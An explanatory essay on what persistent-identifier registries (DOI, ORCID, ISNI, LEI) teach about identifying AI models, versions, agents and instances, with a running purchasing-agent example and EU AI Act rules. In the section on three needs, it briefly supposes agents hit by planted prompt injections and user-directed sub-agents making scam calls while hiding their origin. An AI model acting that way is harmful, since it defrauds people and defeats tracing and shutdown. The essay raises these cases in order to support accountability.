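# What persistent-identifier registries teach about identifying AI models and agents

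## The four registries and the AI identification problem

A persistent identifier is a string of characters that an organisation assigns to one thing so that the string still refers to that thing if its location, owner or name changes. Journal articles have had the Digital Object Identifier (DOI) since 2000. Researchers have the Open Researcher and Contributor ID (ORCID iD), authors and performers have the International Standard Name Identifier (ISNI), and companies have the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). Several hundred million of these identifiers now exist, and libraries, publishers, banks and financial regulators use them every day.

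AI systems have no agreed equivalent. A laboratory sells a model under a product name, replaces the model behind that name when a better one is ready, and rents it to firms that build their own software on it. Some of that software consists of agents, which are running AI systems that act for someone through tools or services. A merchant who receives an order from an agent, or an investigator examining what an agent did, has no standard way to establish which system it was. Many people have proposed identifiers for models and agents, and they face mostly the same decisions that the older registries had to make years ago.

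### One DOI taken apart

The DOI Foundation, the non-profit body that governs the DOI system, uses a real DOI, 10.1000/182, as the example in its introduction, *The Identifier*. The slash separates a prefix, 10.1000, from a suffix, 182. The 10 distinguishes DOIs from other kinds of identifier that use the same lookup technology. The 1000 stands for the registrant, the organisation that registered the DOI, which here is the Foundation itself. Registrants choose their own suffixes, and 182 is the Foundation's number for its handbook. The handbook is the referent, the thing the identifier stands for.

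A reader who wants the handbook types the string into a browser after "doi.org/". The server there looks up the string, finds the web address that the registrant has stored for it, and redirects the browser. Using an identifier to reach the thing it identifies, or information about that thing, is called resolution. The DOI Foundation says, "Persistence is a function of organizations, not of technology." If the Foundation moves the handbook to another website, someone has to update the stored address. One update keeps every old footnote containing 10.1000/182 working, but if nobody makes it, the link goes dead.

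The stored address is one part of the record, the information attached to an identifier. For a journal article, the record can also list the authors, funder, publication date and any retraction. A registry is the database that holds identifiers and their records, and an issuer is an organisation that assigns identifiers to applicants. As the registration authority, the DOI Foundation sets the rules and appoints the issuers. According to Crossref's *Persistent identifiers in research infrastructure policy* (2026), there are 12 issuers, including Crossref, and they share a resolver but not a database. As a result, nobody can search the records of all DOIs in one place.

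The identifier 10.1000/182 refers to the latest version of the handbook, so someone who cited it in 2014 and follows the link today may land on a different text. This is convenient for a reader who wants the current rules but useless for one who wants to know what the rules were in 2014. The product name of an AI model has the same defect, with more serious consequences.

### Where the four registries came from

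The DOI Foundation's *Key Facts on Digital Object Identifier System* traces the DOI to a 1996 proposal from three international publishing trade associations, whose members were moving their journals online and could not rely on web addresses as references because pages kept moving. The Foundation started work in 1998, and the first applications followed in 2000. Publishers also wanted a shared identifier because citations in one publisher's articles often lead to articles on another publisher's site. Without one, each publisher would have needed a separate linking arrangement with every other. A group of publishers founded Crossref in 2000 to avoid that.

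Crossref (2026) counted 186,111,312 records on 25 July 2026, with about 2.03 billion citation links. DataCite (2026), the main issuer for research data, had 108 million publicly findable DOIs at the end of 2025. The total across all issuers reached about 391 million in 2025, and the DOI resolver handled 3.07 billion lookups that December. Software as well as people already depends on these lookups. Machines that identified themselves as such made 19 per cent of them, and the DOI Foundation suspects that the true share is much higher.

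ORCID distinguishes researchers whose names are ambiguous. Many share a name, and others change theirs on marriage or publish under several spellings because journals transliterate their names differently. A database that matches on names will therefore combine some researchers' records and split those of others. An ORCID iD is a 16-character string that stays with one researcher through changes of name and employer. The non-profit organisation of the same name launched the service in October 2012. *Beyond Metadata* (Paul, 2026) reports over 21 million iDs in 2024 and more than 1,400 member organisations, including publishers, funders and universities.

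ISNI grew out of a similar confusion in the book and music trades, where mistaken identity also affects who gets paid. Book Industry Communication's *Introduction to ISNI* (2026) describes two HarperCollins UK authors named Richard Holmes. Both were professors, wrote on similar subjects for the same imprint, and were born within a few months of each other. If the two are confused, a library misfiles a book, and a collecting society may send one man's royalties to the other. ProQuest (2013), a founding member of ISNI, said that organisations that administer rights had the most to gain from it. The other founders included federations of rights societies and the Conference of European National Librarians.

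The ISNI standard dates from March 2012, and the registry started from existing catalogues. A user guide titled *ISNI* estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of its data came from a single pool of name records, to which national and research libraries contribute. An ISNI stands for a public identity, which may or may not coincide with a person. Ruth Rendell, for example, has separate ISNIs for her own name and her pen name, Barbara Vine. By mid-2025 there were around 16.5 million ISNIs. Book Industry Communication reports that English-language publishers can match up to two-thirds of their contemporary authors to an existing number.

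Banks had a costlier version of the same problem. When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, firms that had traded with it could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose. Lehman consisted of many separate legal entities, and each trading partner's database listed them under its own names and codes. Regulators had the same difficulty adding up exposures across the market. In June 2012 the G20 governments endorsed the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a global code for parties to financial transactions, and the first codes appeared that year. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, set up the Global LEI Foundation to run the system.

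An LEI has 20 characters and identifies one legal entity, so a subsidiary and its parent have different LEIs. *The LEI in Numbers*, by the foundation's chief executive (Kech, 2026), reports a total of more than 3.35 million LEIs in the second quarter of 2026. Over 3.1 million were active, and the rest had belonged to entities that no longer operate.

| Identifier | Stands for | Problem behind it | In use since | Size |
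|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | An object, most often an article or dataset | Broken links; citations across publishers | 2000 | About 391 million (2025) |
| ORCID iD | A researcher | Shared and changing author names | 2012 | Over 21 million (2024) |
| ISNI | A public identity | Creators' names across catalogues; royalties | 2012 | About 16.5 million (mid-2025) |
| LEI | A legal entity | Unidentifiable trading partners in the 2008 crisis | 2012 | Over 3.35 million (mid-2026) |

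Before the four registries opened, someone had usually already defined the things they would number. An editor decides when an article is finished, a state's business register establishes that a company exists, and librarians had spent decades distinguishing one John Smith from another. ISNI's founders had to choose between numbering persons and public identities, but both were familiar concepts. Nobody has yet defined what to number for AI systems, and there are more candidates than one might expect.

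### A purchasing agent and six things to identify

Suppose a bicycle repair company with fifteen staff sets up a purchasing agent to keep its shelves stocked. The company writes the instructions, gives the agent a payment card with a monthly limit and connects it to the ordering systems of several parts merchants. The agent's model belongs to a large AI laboratory and runs on the laboratory's computers. At each step, the company's software sends the model the instructions, the stock list and a log of what has happened so far. The model sends back the next action, such as searching a merchant's catalogue or ordering forty inner tubes, and the software carries it out.

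The arrangement works well through the winter. In April the laboratory updates the model but keeps the product name, and tells its customers the new version is better. The company changes nothing. A week later the agent misreads a pack size and orders forty boxes of inner tubes instead of the usual forty tubes.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not revised the model's system card since its first release. A system card describes a system's properties and test results. A customer who looked up GPT-4 by name at that time found a description of an earlier version.

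The merchant could be said to have done business with a product, a model version or a hosted service. The product is the easiest to identify, and its name was the same in March and April. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The laboratory replaced one set with another, so the model version changed. The hosted service is the model together with the servers, the filters and any standing instructions that the laboratory adds. The laboratory can change a filter without changing the weights, and it can put more than one model behind a single service, as OpenAI did when it ran ChatGPT on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

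The agent is the thing the bicycle company built. It consists of a model put to work with particular instructions, tools and a payment card, and the company would probably go on calling it "our purchasing agent" even after moving it to a rival laboratory's model. The operator is the company itself, the organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does. (Chan and colleagues write of a "deployer", by which they mean an organisation that runs AI systems for users. In this example that is the laboratory.)

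An instance is narrower than any of these. It is one run of a system, with its own user and interaction history, so two people chatting with the same model at the same moment are using two instances. Chan and colleagues count even a regenerated chatbot answer as the start of a new instance. If the purchasing agent starts a new session every working morning, the company has one agent and about 250 instances a year.

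Chan and colleagues would give the identifier to the instance. In the simple design they examine, the identifier has two parts, one shared by every instance of a system and one unique to the instance, similar in form to the prefix and suffix of a DOI. They add that the system part should change whenever the underlying model does. On the morning of the April update, the bicycle company's agent would therefore begin to present a different system identifier to every merchant, though nobody at the company had changed the agent. This would suit a merchant who wants to know what has changed, but a merchant who keeps a list of trusted customers' agents would stop seeing a familiar agent and instead see an apparently new one with the same payment card.

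### Three needs

The case for identifying AI systems rests on what an identifier would let a relying party, meaning anyone who acts on it, do. Chan and colleagues begin with the problem that, without identifiers, a user may be unable to check whether a system has a safety certification, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They compare an AI identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance history of that particular aircraft. Their case studies are hypothetical, so they show how an identifier might help but don't measure how often it would. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, chiefly where AI systems move money or contact people, and a purchasing agent clearly does so.

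Before any sale, a parts merchant might agree to accept orders without human confirmation from agents certified as having passed a security test. Chan and colleagues describe a scheme in which a trusted third party inspects an agent's interaction history for prompt injection, which is text that an attacker has planted to redirect the agent, and then adds a certification to the agent's identifier. The inspector could instead send the certificate straight to the merchant, but the merchant would still need some identifier to tell which agent it belonged to. The inspection reduces privacy because the inspector sees the whole history, and Chan and colleagues suggest behavioural tests as a possible substitute.

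The April update makes certification harder. Suppose the merchant relies on a more general test that an auditor ran on the laboratory's model in February. A certificate that names the product still looks valid in April, although the agent no longer uses the weights that were tested. If the certificate named the model version instead, the merchant could detect the mismatch, provided they could find out which version was running.

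After the forty boxes arrive, the merchant wants to know who will pay for the return. The payment card is enough to identify the bicycle company, without any AI identifier. But the card does not help anyone discover that the error began with a change of model, which the company would need to show if it wanted the laboratory to bear part of the loss. Tracing is harder when an agent hides its origin. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates sub-agents, perhaps through several AI providers, and has each of them make scam telephone calls. If the telephone company logged an identifier with every call, and each sub-agent's identifier linked back to the agent that created it, police could follow the links to the user. The researchers concede that police might also find the user by tracing internet addresses, in which case identifiers would mainly save time. Scammers could also choose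 providers that issue no identifiers, unless telephone companies refused to connect calls without one.

Stopping an agent is the most urgent need, and the one present tools seem least able to meet. If the fault sends the purchasing agent into a loop on a Saturday night, when nobody is at the repair shop, it could place and cancel orders every few seconds. A merchant can revoke the access key that the agent uses on its site, but the agent then carries on at the next merchant, which issued a different key and cannot tell that it is the same agent. If the agent presented the same identifier everywhere, several merchants could report it to the laboratory, which could investigate, cut off the agent's access to the model and notify the company. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a provider may ignore such reports, and that they do not know how much damage such agents would do.

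Their scenario also requires a provider to call. If a company downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own computer, there is no laboratory between the agent and the merchants. Chan and colleagues leave the practical details of that case to later work, but suggest following the example of Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the issuing of security certificates to websites. A similar service could give the agent an identifier, but on a Saturday night only the repair shop's staff could switch the agent off.

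## What an AI identifier should refer to

A registry cannot issue identifiers until it has a rule for when two things count as the same. For example, the hardback and paperback of a novel have different ISBNs, the numbers booksellers order by, because a shop that orders one does not want to receive the other. A literary prize, however, is awarded to the novel regardless of binding. How finely a registry distinguishes between things is called its granularity. If it is too coarse, one identifier covers things that users need to tell apart, and if it is too fine, users have to track differences that do not matter to them.

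### The rules of the older registries

ORCID assigns identifiers to people. Vidal and Monperrus (2026) note in *AICID* that ORCID's terms of service define a registrant as a natural person, which excludes AI systems. ISNI assigns identifiers to public identities, and the LEI system assigns them to legal entities. A company keeps its LEI even if its name, owners and entire staff change. Two subsidiaries need separate LEIs even if they share a director and an office.

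These rules are workable because facts outside the registry mostly determine how many things there are to identify. A researcher has one body, a pen name appears on the cover of a book, and a business register shows when a company began. Nobody can copy a researcher or run last year's version of a company alongside this year's.

Datasets and software often exist in several versions at once. Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, therefore registers two DOIs for a new upload. One identifies that exact version. The other, which Zenodo calls the concept DOI, identifies all the versions together and leads to the newest. If the owner later uploads a corrected file, it gets its own version DOI and the concept DOI then leads to it. Scientists can cite the version DOI so that others can repeat a calculation, or the concept DOI if they only want to credit the dataset. The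 identifier for the DOI Foundation's handbook works like a concept DOI.

Some AI models already have DOIs. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, lets owners register DOIs for their models, and a table on the site lists about a hundred models with their DOIs. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 10.57967/hf/0039. A version of the small model DistilBERT, trained further to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, has 10.57967/hf/0181. A translation model in GGUF, a file format used mostly for compressed copies, also has a DOI.

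Each DOI in this scheme identifies a repository, which is a folder of files with one owner, and owners decide how to divide their work into repositories. One DOI in the table belongs to a repository named "Flux-Ultimate-LoRA-Collection". A LoRA is a small add-on that adjusts a larger model, so this single DOI appears to cover a whole set of them. Adjacent numbers don't reliably indicate related models. A Chinese language model called Mengzi has the suffix hf/0023 and its finance edition has hf/0024, but hf/0025 is a model of a different design. Readers can't work out from the DOIs alone which model came from which, so someone has to write that relationship into the record.

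### Identifiers computed from the content

A DOI is an assigned identifier, meaning that somebody chose the string and recorded what it stands for. Software can also compute an identifier from the thing itself. A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct another file that produces the same string.

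Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, makes its identifiers this way and calls them SWHIDs. The SWHID for the text of a software licence, version 3 of the GNU General Public License, is swh:1:cnt:94a9ed024d3859793618152ea559a168bbcbb5e2. The "swh" names the scheme, the 1 gives its version, "cnt" (short for content) marks the referent as a single file, and the last 40 characters are the hash. For a folder, the software computes a hash from the names and hashes of everything inside, so a change to any file also changes the folder's identifier. Two people with the same file will compute the same SWHID without contacting each other or any issuer.

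This works well for downloadable models, up to a point. An auditor who tests a model can write the hash of the weights file into the certificate, and anyone with a copy of the file can check whether it is the one tested. But the same model can be stored in different files. An engineer might save the weights in another format, or split a large file into ten so that it downloads more reliably. The model answers exactly as it did before, but none of the new files has the old hash, so the certificate appears not to apply.

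A registry could avoid this problem by hashing the weights in an agreed order and ignoring how the file packages them, but compressing the model would still change the hash. To fit a model onto a smaller computer, engineers round each weight to fewer digits, a process called quantisation. The compressed copy usually behaves much like the original, though not identically. But its hash is no closer to the original's than to an unrelated model's, so comparing hashes can show whether two files are identical but not how much they differ.

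Customers of a hosted service cannot hash the model's weights, because the weights never leave the laboratory's computers. The laboratory could publish a hash, but customers would have to trust that it matched the weights in use. Outsiders can test a service's answers for signs of which model produced them, but this yields evidence rather than an identifier. Even an accurate hash of the weights would not reflect changes to the service's filters or standing instructions.

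### Systems and instances

The two-part identifier that Chan and colleagues examine, system_identifier:instance_identifier, is therefore assigned. By a system they mean a model together with the software that runs it. They treat each user's conversation with a system as a separate instance because what happens in one conversation does not normally affect another. For example, if an attacker plants a malicious instruction in a conversation, it can affect the rest of that conversation but normally not a stranger's conversation with the same system, unless the two share something such as a bank account.

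The same reasoning produces their rules for awkward events:

- **A user reopens a saved conversation.** The instance keeps its identifier, because earlier incidents may help to explain what it does next. Chan and colleagues offer this rule tentatively, and would also accept a new identifier with a link to the old one.
- **A user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions.** The conversation has split into two branches that no longer influence each other. Each branch gets an identifier, with a link to their common ancestor.
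- **Software combines several instances into one.** The composite gets a new identifier and links to its parts, since the parts may carry on separately.
- **A customer fine-tunes a system**, which means training it further on extra examples. The system part of the identifier changes, because the behaviour may have changed, and it links back to the original system.

A company that runs AI systems for others can apply these rules only to events that pass through its own software. If a user copies an old conversation into a new chat, the new instance has the old one's full history but no link to it. A user can also combine two hosted instances with a program on a home computer, and the company will see only two ordinary customer sessions. Chan and colleagues suggest that the company could search for suspicious similarities between a user's inputs, but they consider this invasive and perhaps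 appropriate only where the stakes are high.

They also note in a footnote that if every branch links to its ancestor, it makes little difference whether the registry counts the earlier conversation as part of the branch or as a separate instance. A relying party can follow the link and find the same incidents either way. This point deserves more prominence because it makes the choice of granularity somewhat less important and the links more so. A registry can still work with a debatable boundary if it records which instance came from which. Without that record, even a perfect boundary is of limited use to a merchant, who can't find out what happened before it.

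The scheme gives the bicycle company's agent no lasting identifier of its own. All the laboratory's customers share the system identifier, and the instance identifier lasts only until the agent starts afresh the next morning. Chan and colleagues come closer when they suggest that a firm building its own system on a laboratory's system should either link to the laboratory's identifier or copy the information into its own. The bicycle company could thus register its agent as a system, but a system's identifier changes with its model, so the agent would still lack a lasting one.

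### The European Union's test for a new model

Regulators have had to settle the same question, because a legal duty to document a model must apply to something specific. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whether a changed model counts as a new one depends mainly on who changed it.

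The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, the long initial training that gives it its general abilities. It treats anything the provider does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning, as part of the life of the same model, both before and after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, shows that under the earlier draft a provider's own modifications could have created a new model.

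A different rule applies to a company that modifies somebody else's model. It becomes the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. If a laboratory used 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model, the threshold for an outsider would be 2 × 10²⁴.

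Laboratories often keep their training figures secret, so the Commission supplies fallback values for outsiders who can neither find out nor estimate the original figure. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for all others. If the model in the example did not count as having systemic risk, an outsider who could not learn its training figure would reach the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²² operations, after one-sixtieth of the computation.

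The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because the computation needed to train on a given quantity of data grows with the size of the model, so a fixed amount would have treated modifiers of large models more harshly. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this for developers and adds that a modifier who does reach the threshold has to document only the modification. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines.

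Computation is a poor measure of how differently a model behaves, though it is easy to count. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They prefer to start from behaviour, which an assessor could measure directly by comparing the two models' scores across a range of abilities or their answers to the same individual questions. Because such testing is expensive, they also propose cheaper indicators, such as the fine-tuning method and the amount of data, once experiments have established how well these predict a change in behaviour. They leave the threshold to policymakers.

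The researchers mention the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after every plank has been replaced. A model whose engineers have rewritten all its code for faster hardware might behave exactly as before, in which case a behavioural test would count it as the same model. A safety regulator would worry more about the opposite case, where a small modification changes the model's behaviour in a dangerous way. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that fine-tuning can make a model highly knowledgeable about chemical or biological weapons. If this took only a modest amount of computation, the one-third test would not catch it, and the Commission would have to rely on its more general criterion of a significant change in risk.

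EU law has another test for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Such a system counts as new after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the law or its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count, even if the system keeps learning after its release. The same statute's rule for models therefore depends on who made the change, while its rule for systems depends on what the provider foresaw. Both are reasonable ways to decide who must do new paperwork and when, but they do not establish whether the merchant is dealing with the weights that the auditor tested in February.

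### Six hard cases

The table applies three of these rules to changes that any registry of AI systems would meet early on.

| Case | Hash of the file | Chan and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | New | No explicit rule | Normally the same model |
| Fine-tuned model | New | New system identifier, with a link | Same model if the provider did it; otherwise the one-third test |
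| Merged model | New | New identifier for combined instances; no explicit rule for merged weights | Same model if the provider did it; for outsiders, unclear which parent is the "original" |
| Silent update under one product name | New, but customers cannot compute it | New system identifier | Same model, if it comes from the same pre-training run |
| Agent moved to another model | New for the model; none for the agent | New system identifier | No rule for agents |
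| Agent's memory copied to another agent | Same until either copy changes | New instance, with a link to its ancestor | No rule for agents |

A compressed copy of a model shows why one level of identifier cannot serve everyone. A historian of technology would call it the same model. An auditor should be more careful, because rounding the weights might have weakened the model's resistance to planted instructions, which only a new test would show. A separate identifier with a link marked "compressed from" would give both what they need. GGUF repositories on Hugging Face have separate DOIs, but whether a reader can find the link to the original model depends on what the owner wrote in the description.

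Many laboratories let customers fine-tune a model through the laboratory's own service, which raises the question of who modified it. The customer supplies the examples, but the laboratory trains the model on its own computers and keeps the resulting weights. The European Commission decides case by case whether the laboratory or the customer has modified the model, and considers control over the weights an important factor. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, according to later answers from the Commission's AI Office, the duties likewise depend on the degree of modification and on operational control. An identification scheme need not settle who modified the model, provided that the record names both parties. Chan and colleagues' rule of assigning a new system identifier works whichever party did the fine-tuning.

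Version numbers are a poor fit for merged models, which have more than one parent. The German consultancy TNG made DeepSeek-TNG-R1T2-Chimera by combining the weights of three models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and the Hugging Face table lists a DOI for it. It is not a new version of any one of them, and all three remain available. When two companies merge, at least one usually ceases to exist, so the LEI system can close one record and point to the surviving company. A merged model's record needs links to several parents that still exist. The Commission's one-third test compares a modification with "the original model", which fits badly when there are three originals. Orrick notes that the final guidelines explain how to count the computation behind merged models, but that total does not identify any of the parent models.

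The rules differ most on the silent update in April. Under Chan and colleagues' rule, the bicycle company's supplier has put a new system behind an old name. Under the Commission's, it is probably the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle. The two rules are compatible if they identify different things, as Zenodo's two kinds of DOI do. What the Commission calls a model resembles what a concept DOI identifies, a line of related versions for which someone must keep the documentation current. A merchant's certificate needs the equivalent of a version DOI, which identifies a single version. The product name is less precise than either, because the laboratory could keep it while replacing the whole line with a newly pre-trained model, which the Commission would count as a second model.

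Copied memory has no good precedent in the older registries. Suppose the bicycle company opens a second shop and gives its new purchasing agent a copy of everything the first has stored, including its supplier notes and order log. Both agents now have the same past, and neither has a better claim to it. If an attacker had put a false instruction in the notes before they were copied, both agents would have it. The new agent should have its own identifier because the two will place different orders from that day on. It should also have a link to the first, because a merchant who later discovers the false instruction needs to find them both. Chan and colleagues add that an incident involving one agent may be a warning about the other.

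The rules in the table offer almost no help with the remaining case, an agent whose model changes. Two of them are about models, and the third would give the agent a new identifier each time its model changed.

### Letting the operator decide

Vidal and Monperrus write that in AICID, their ORCID-like scheme for AI scientists, "the ultimate authority over the entity's persistence over time is the human operator." One operator might take out a new identifier whenever a leading laboratory releases a model, while another might keep the old identifier because the same release made little difference to the work. They add that the operator may even consult the AI agent.

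This approach has much in its favor, because the operator knows what the agent consists of. Most of the bicycle company's agent has nothing to do with the laboratory, including its instructions, list of preferred suppliers, spending limit and accumulated notes about slow merchants. A registry's staff could not judge from outside how much of this had survived a change of model. They have no equivalent of the business register to consult, and if Pacchiardi and colleagues are right that there is no objective boundary even between models, there is unlikely to be one between agents. ISNI already works in a similar way, in that an author decides when to begin writing under another name and the registry records the result.

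The objection is that an operator could use this freedom to shed a bad history. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent a month placing and cancelling orders, and half the merchants in the country have blocked it. The company then announces that it has retired the agent and built another, with the same instructions and notes but a new identifier. Directors of indebted firms have long done something similar, letting a firm fail and carrying on the same trade through a new one, which lawyers call a phoenix company. The LEI system correctly gives the new firm its own code, because it is a new legal entity.

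The reverse abuse, in which an operator keeps a respected identifier and replaces everything behind it, may prove more tempting. Merchants value the reputation of an agent that has paid its bills for three years, and its owner could reuse the identifier for a cheaper model with different instructions, or sell the identifier to someone else.

AICID partly defends against shedding by requiring every identifier to link to the ORCID iD of at least one person. A journal editor who distrusts a new AI author can look up that person and see what else they have registered. This works only if retired identifiers stay visible and people cannot use a colleague's iD in place of their own. The defence is even weaker in commerce, because forming another company is cheap.

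*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a better idea for dealing with the reverse abuse, in which an operator keeps an agent's name after changing its model. The paper describes a prototype registry where developers can publish agents for others to find and reuse. The registry attaches test results and similar evidence to one version of an agent, not to its name, so the old results stay with the old version even if the operator keeps the name. It also keeps a log of the agent's history that users can add to but not delete from. The paper calls for registries to show whether an agent is active, deprecated, retired or revoked, with the date and the reason.

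The operator should decide what to call an agent, and the registry should decide what history follows it. A registry could require a link to the predecessor whenever a new agent inherits an old one's instructions, stored memory or payment account. Some operators would omit the link, but the registry could then punish them for making a false statement, because the rules would not leave the matter to their judgement. Merchants can also protect themselves by giving agents without a history a low spending limit, so an operator who discards a bad record has to start again with a low limit. This would not stop a fraudster who wants to make one large purchase and disappear, but neither would any rule about when an agent remains the same.

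### Six identifiers for one purchasing agent

If different users need different levels, a scheme can give each level its own identifier and record the links between them. For the bicycle company, the identifiers would look like this.

| Level | What it stands for | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The bicycle company | When another legal entity takes over the agent |
| Agent | The purchasing agent, through changes of model | When the company builds or copies another agent |
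| Product | Everything the laboratory sells under one name | When the laboratory launches another product |
| Hosted service | One configuration of model, filters and standing instructions | When the laboratory changes any of them |
| Model version | One fixed set of weights | When the weights change |
| Instance | One working morning's session | Each time the agent starts afresh |

The operator level is the easiest to fill, because companies already have registration numbers and many have LEIs. There is also some legal pressure to fill it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that under guidelines the European Commission adopted in July 2026, an AI agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A shop assistant on the telephone would need only the bicycle company's name, but a merchant's ordering software would be better off with the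 company's number, since two repair shops may have the same name.

A model version can have both an assigned identifier and a hash. The laboratory would publish a readable version name for everyday use, and an auditor with access to the weights could use the hash to confirm which file the name refers to. Converting the file to another format would add a hash under the same version name. A compressed copy would count as a separate version, linked to the original.

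When ordering inner tubes, the agent could present two identifiers instead of six, its own and that of the instance running that morning. The agent's record would lead to the company, and the instance's record to the service configuration and model version in use that day. When the laboratory updates the model in April, the agent's identifier stays the same, so a merchant who keeps a list of trusted customers' agents still recognises it. The service and version identifiers change, so a merchant who relies on the February security test can see that it no longer applies and ask for confirmation before shipping forty boxes. If the company moves to a rival laboratory in June, the product identifier also changes, but the first merchant's list still works.

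However, the bicycle company controls only two or three of these levels and has to get the rest from the laboratory. Pautsch and colleagues found that agent descriptions lack stable identifiers for the components they mention, which makes links between registries fragile. In *Research on Metadata Standards for AI Models*, Qin and Jiang counted nearly 20 specifications for describing models, compared six in detail, and looked at how six hosting platforms describe models in practice. They found no common standard, different names for the same information, and poor handling of versions, even though models change constantly. If the laboratory publishes no version identifier, the company can record only the product name and the date of each order, and a merchant who looks up the forty boxes will find the March weights and the April weights under the same name.

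## Duplicates and conflation

When the laboratory puts new weights behind an old product name in April, one identifier covers two different models. Librarians call this error conflation. The opposite error is a duplicate, a second identifier for something that already has one. A merchant who looks up only one of an agent's two identifiers finds only some of the complaints against it. If two agents share an identifier, the merchant may blame one for orders that the other placed.

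A registry that demands more agreement before it treats two records as the same usually produces fewer conflations but more duplicates. For example, two professors named Richard Holmes wrote for the same HarperCollins imprint. If a registry matches authors by name, subject and publisher alone, it will merge the two men. If it also requires the same date of birth, it will keep them apart, but a typing error in one date will then give one Richard Holmes two identifiers. Better data can reduce both errors at once, but changing the matching threshold on the same data cannot.

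At a library summit in 2019, some ISNI contributors complained that they could not correct wrong dates through their automatic updates. According to ISNI's notes (2019), staff explained that the matching program gives dates great weight to prevent mixed identities, and rejects any request whose dates conflict with the existing record. The program therefore treats a corrected date of birth as evidence of a different person, and someone has to make the correction by hand.

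Libraries prefer duplicates to conflated identities. *ISNI and traditional authority work* (Armitage, Cuneo and colleagues, 2020) says that ISNI's matching is extremely cautious because duplicates are much easier to merge than conflated identities are to separate, and that duplicates are common as a result. After a merger, the old number can lead to the surviving record. To undo a conflation, someone has to decide which person each book and date belongs to, and everyone who has used the shared number has to do the same. The research catalogue OpenAlex also doesn't automatically merge two author profiles that share an ORCID iD, and OpenAlex's *ORCID* gives the same reason.

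This preference suits a library much better than a merchant. A duplicate in a library means an extra search for a reader, but the operator of an agent that a merchant has blocked could use a duplicate to get around the block.

### Trillions of pairs

The obvious way to find duplicates is to compare every record with every other. The LEI system had 3,357,829 records in June 2026, according to the *Global LEI Data Quality Report June 2026* from the Global LEI Foundation (GLEIF, 2026). A registry with *n* records has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or about 5.6 trillion for the LEI system. A computer that compared a million pairs a second would need about 65 days.

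More computers would make the comparisons fast enough but would not reduce the number of false alarms. A test that wrongly flagged only one pair in a million would still produce 5.6 million false alarms, more than one for every record in the system, and a person would have to check each one.

Registries avoid most of this work in two ways. They check each record when it arrives, which takes about 3.4 million comparisons for a new LEI instead of trillions. They also run a quick test first, such as whether two records have the same registration number or a similar name, and then compare the remaining candidates more carefully. If the quick test discards a real duplicate, the registry never compares that pair carefully.

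### Relying on the registrant

Two DOIs can't be the same string, because each registrant has its own prefix and only has to avoid using a suffix twice. But Crossref acknowledges that nothing in the DOI system prevents two agencies from each giving the same article a DOI, since they share no database. Suppose a journal registers an article through Crossref, and a university registers the author's copy through DataCite. Some readers will cite one DOI and some the other, and a count of citations to either will be too low. Whether this is an error depends on whether the DOIs identify the article or its two copies.

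ORCID leaves more to the individual. *We Can Make a Better Use of ORCID* (Baglioni, Manghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a registration process that required only a first name and a working email address. The software checked whether the address was already in the registry and warned the researcher about existing records with a similar name. A researcher who later discovered a second iD could choose one as the main record and redirect the other to it. ORCID's staff also looked for duplicates after registration.

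The email check fails when people have several addresses. Jisc's *ORCIDs in the Wild* (2021), a collection of stories from British universities, describes a professor at Leeds who asked whether he could have "3 or 4" iDs, one for each of his email addresses. It also repeats a report of one person with eleven. Many people see the iD as just a number required by a form, and get a new one whenever another form requires it. OpenAlex blames journal submission systems, which offer to create an iD during submission, and finds that many researchers end up with two or three over a career.

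Jisc's stories also include two cases of conflation at the University of Northampton. In one, a research student registered on behalf of a group, and all its members used that iD for their joint and separate publications. In the other, a married couple who worked in different fields shared an iD because they shared everything else, including a bank account. ORCID's software could hardly have caught either case, because each registration came from a real researcher with a valid email address.

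### How ISNI matches names

ISNI receives most of its names in bulk from libraries and other contributors, so it can't ask each author to check for an existing record. A program compares the incoming names with the database and assigns a number if it finds enough agreement. According to the user guide *ISNI*, three sources are enough if they all come from the libraries' shared pool of name records, and two are enough if at least one comes from outside it. Other rules cover cases such as unusual names and especially detailed records.

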